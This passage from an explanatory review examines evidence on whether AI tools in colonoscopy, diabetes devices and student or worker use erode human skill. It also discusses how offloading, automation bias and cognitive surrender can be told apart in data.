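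The mix of patients may also have changed. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme in January 2022, so the centres could take more people from their waiting lists. They carried out 1,382 examinations in the second period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, below the 28.4% they found before it was introduced. That difference could be chance, but randomized trials had led people to expect an improvement of about eight points. If the later patients had fewer adenomas, the detection rates in the second period would be low both with and without AI.

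*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they had AI, while they used it, and after they stopped using it. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, based on 5,013 examinations in total.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
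| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group got significantly worse after the AI was removed. The inexperienced doctors had reached their best results only with the AI. Their 36.3% detection rate afterwards overstates how well they did, because the three who had found polyps least often at the start did few examinations in the last phase. When Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between the doctors, the group's detection rate was about the same as at the start (odds ratio 1.03, 95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34), though that estimate isn't adjusted for differences between patients. The experienced doctors didn't benefit from the AI, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill.

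Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped altogether. The Polish decline may therefore be temporary. If so, those doctors could still find adenomas but had become less watchful while AI was part of their routine, which is closer to what automation researchers call complacency. A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues also found that detection without AI did not decline, although doctors may have improved over that time for other reasons.

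There is little evidence of lasting harm. *Augmentation or erosion?* identified direct evidence of lost skill from medical AI in only one study, the Polish one. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary in *Endoscopy* on Okumura's results, attributes the risk of deskilling to over-reliance on AI, "referred to as automation bias." Automation bias might cause lost skill, but a lower detection rate without AI is not itself automation bias, because a doctor working without AI can't follow its bad advice or wait for its warnings.

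### Diabetes devices and disengagement

People with diabetes have to track their blood sugar, and over the past decade their devices have taken over more of that work. For *Can Computing Systems Eventually Disappear?* (2026), Meng, Zhan and colleagues interviewed the same 37 patients in five rounds between 2017 and 2025. They also interviewed 15 clinicians, designers and vendors. During those years, the technology moved from finger-prick meters to sensors that measure glucose continuously, and then to systems that predict dangerous levels and deliver insulin automatically.

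Meng and colleagues describe three stages. At first, patients compared and checked their readings and tried to work out what caused them. Later, they increasingly acted on the system's conclusions instead of interpreting the data. In the last stage, called "continued use with cognitive disengagement," patients still used the device but mostly responded to its alarms. Some patients skipped a stage or returned to an earlier one.

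Meng and colleagues distinguish disengagement from both offloading and automation bias. A patient who lets a device store and chart the readings is offloading, but may still study the chart and ask why Tuesday was so bad, whereas a disengaged patient has largely stopped asking such questions. Years of offloading may, but need not, lead to disengagement. Automation bias, as Meng and colleagues use the term, concerns wrong decisions that people make by following a device without checking, so a disengaged patient whose device works perfectly may never make such a decision.

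Shaw and Nave separate surrender from the older concepts on much the same grounds, but surrender differs from disengagement. Someone who surrenders has a question, however briefly, and takes the AI's answer, while a disengaged patient may no longer have the question at all. According to Meng and colleagues, disengagement can develop through daily repetition, even if the patient never decides to hand over judgment or uses a product that anyone calls AI.

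Disengagement is closer to surrender in the sense of a lasting disposition, and the diabetes study is the best field evidence discussed here that such a disposition can develop over years. But it is a small interview study, designed to describe a process rather than to estimate how common it is. The patients' devices also changed while the patients gained experience, and someone who has lived with diabetes for eight more years may question a reading less often because they already know what it means.

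Patients may want to disengage much of the time. Meng and colleagues found that clinicians put timely treatment ahead of patients' understanding, designers reduced complex data to simple signals, and engineers tried to minimize what users had to do. These choices spare patients work, but they become dangerous when a sensor fails and patients who have stopped interpreting their own condition suddenly have to do it again.

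### What students and workers report

*A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon, 2026) found 584 empirical papers on how digital technology might harm thinking. Only 21 concerned AI, and these relied overwhelmingly on self-reports.

In *Thinking Less, Trusting More*, Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) surveyed 299 STEM students at five North American universities between April and June 2025. The students rated their agreement with statements about their trust in generative AI, their use of it in coursework and their habits of thought. The table shows how strongly these measures were related. A value of −0.66 means that students who were one standard deviation higher on the first measure scored, on average, 0.66 standard deviations lower on the second.

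| Relationship | Standardized coefficient |
|---|---|
| Trust in AI and routine use | 0.64 |
| Routine use and reflection | −0.66 |
| Routine use and critical thinking | −0.41 |
| Routine use and need for understanding | −0.21 |

"Reflection" here means monitoring one's own understanding and noticing gaps in it. "Need for understanding" is a wish to know why something works, and resembles need for cognition. Students who enjoyed technology, felt confident with computers and tolerated risk used AI more and reported less of all three habits. These relationships were similar for students with more AI experience and for those further into their degrees.

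The exact figures may be unreliable, because at least three of the printed confidence intervals exclude their own estimates. The estimate for need for understanding, for instance, is −0.21, but its interval runs from 0.09 to 0.34. Missing minus signs would explain this mismatch, but not all of the others.

*Human–AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (Al-Refai, Colunga Reyes and colleagues, 2025) summarizes two other surveys that are often cited alongside this one. Lee and colleagues (2025) surveyed knowledge workers, people whose jobs depend on processing information, on their use of generative AI. The workers reported putting less effort into analysis and more into managing the AI's output and fitting it into their work, especially when they were highly confident in the AI. Gerlich (2025) found that heavier users of AI tools did worse on assessments of critical thinking.

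The result from Lee and colleagues could reflect offloading as easily as surrender. Someone who has a chatbot draft a market analysis, then checks it and adapts it for a client, has moved their effort to a different part of the job. Whether they have surrendered depends on how carefully they check, which a general shift in effort doesn't show.

### Why these correlations can't settle the direction

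A correlation between AI use and less reflection does not show which causes the other. Using AI may make students reflect less, or students who reflect less may use AI more. A heavy workload could also cause both, by leaving students little time to think and a strong reason to ask a chatbot.

A single survey cannot show whether need for cognition affects people's use of AI or is affected by it. In the Wharton experiments, Shaw and Nave treated need for cognition as a trait people already had, which might make them less likely to consult the chatbot. Choudhuri and colleagues treat a similar trait as a result of using AI, even though they describe it as a stable difference between people.

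Choudhuri and colleagues also report that trust in AI reduces reflection by increasing use. Their analysis assumes that trust comes first, use second and reflection last, so it can't establish that order. They acknowledge that their survey can show only associations. The influence would run both ways if, as they suggest, there is a "cognitive debt cycle" in which students who delegate more become less able to work alone and so delegate still more.

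Repeating the survey with the same students would help show whether AI use came first. If two students reflected equally in the autumn, and the one who used AI more reflected less by spring, that would be better evidence that it did. Workload could still explain the difference, so randomized trials such as the one by Bastani and colleagues are more convincing.

### Why people may be unable to report surrender

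Questionnaires that ask students whether they question what they read may miss cognitive surrender. Shaw and Nave suggest that people who surrender may come to think of the AI's reasoning as their own, so they could honestly answer yes. Noticing that one hasn't thought about something also takes some of the self-monitoring that surrender is supposed to suspend. This is a realistic worry because the Wharton participants who had a chatbot were more confident than those who worked alone.

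A survey may therefore miss the most complete cases of surrender. It could also overstate surrender if heavy users have read that AI makes people lazy and describe themselves that way. Researchers can't tell which error is larger without a separate measure of behaviour.

Other people know what they did but won't admit it. In an earlier study of 70 undergraduates, cited by Rismanchian and colleagues, more than half of the students whose work showed clear signs of AI use denied using it. Surveys of high-school students have found little or no change in self-reported cheating since ChatGPT appeared, although the ALEKS records show a large change in how students of that age work. Anonymous questionnaires may make people more willing to admit what they know they did, but they don't help people report what they haven't noticed.

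The diabetes interviews share this weakness, since patients can describe only the changes they are aware of. But Meng and colleagues asked the same questions in each round, so they could compare a patient's explanations over the years rather than depend on the patient's memory of having changed.

### What each kind of data can detect

Detecting automation bias requires knowing when the aid was wrong or silent. In the trial with physicians in Pakistan, the researchers knew because they had inserted the errors themselves. Hospital records can sometimes show this later, as they did for the heart tracings that a computer had misread. None of the classroom, clinic and survey data described here includes this information.

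| Data | Cognitive offloading | Automation bias | Cognitive surrender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study times and test scores | Yes, for large groups, if less time on problems that AI can solve means that students are using it | No, because nobody recorded what the AI answered | Not separately from deliberate copying |
| Detection rates without AI | No, only a possible after-effect | No, because there is no advice to follow | No, only a possible after-effect |
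| Repeated interviews | Yes, when people describe which tasks they leave to a device | Only if people remember specific mistakes | Partly, as a lasting disposition, if people notice the change |
| One-off questionnaires | Yes, as people's own estimate of what they hand over | No | No, only related attitudes and habits |

Researchers could come closer to detecting surrender in ordinary records if the records included people's conversations with the AI and the times they submitted their answers. Researchers would still need to ask whether a student who immediately copied an answer believed it or just wanted to finish.
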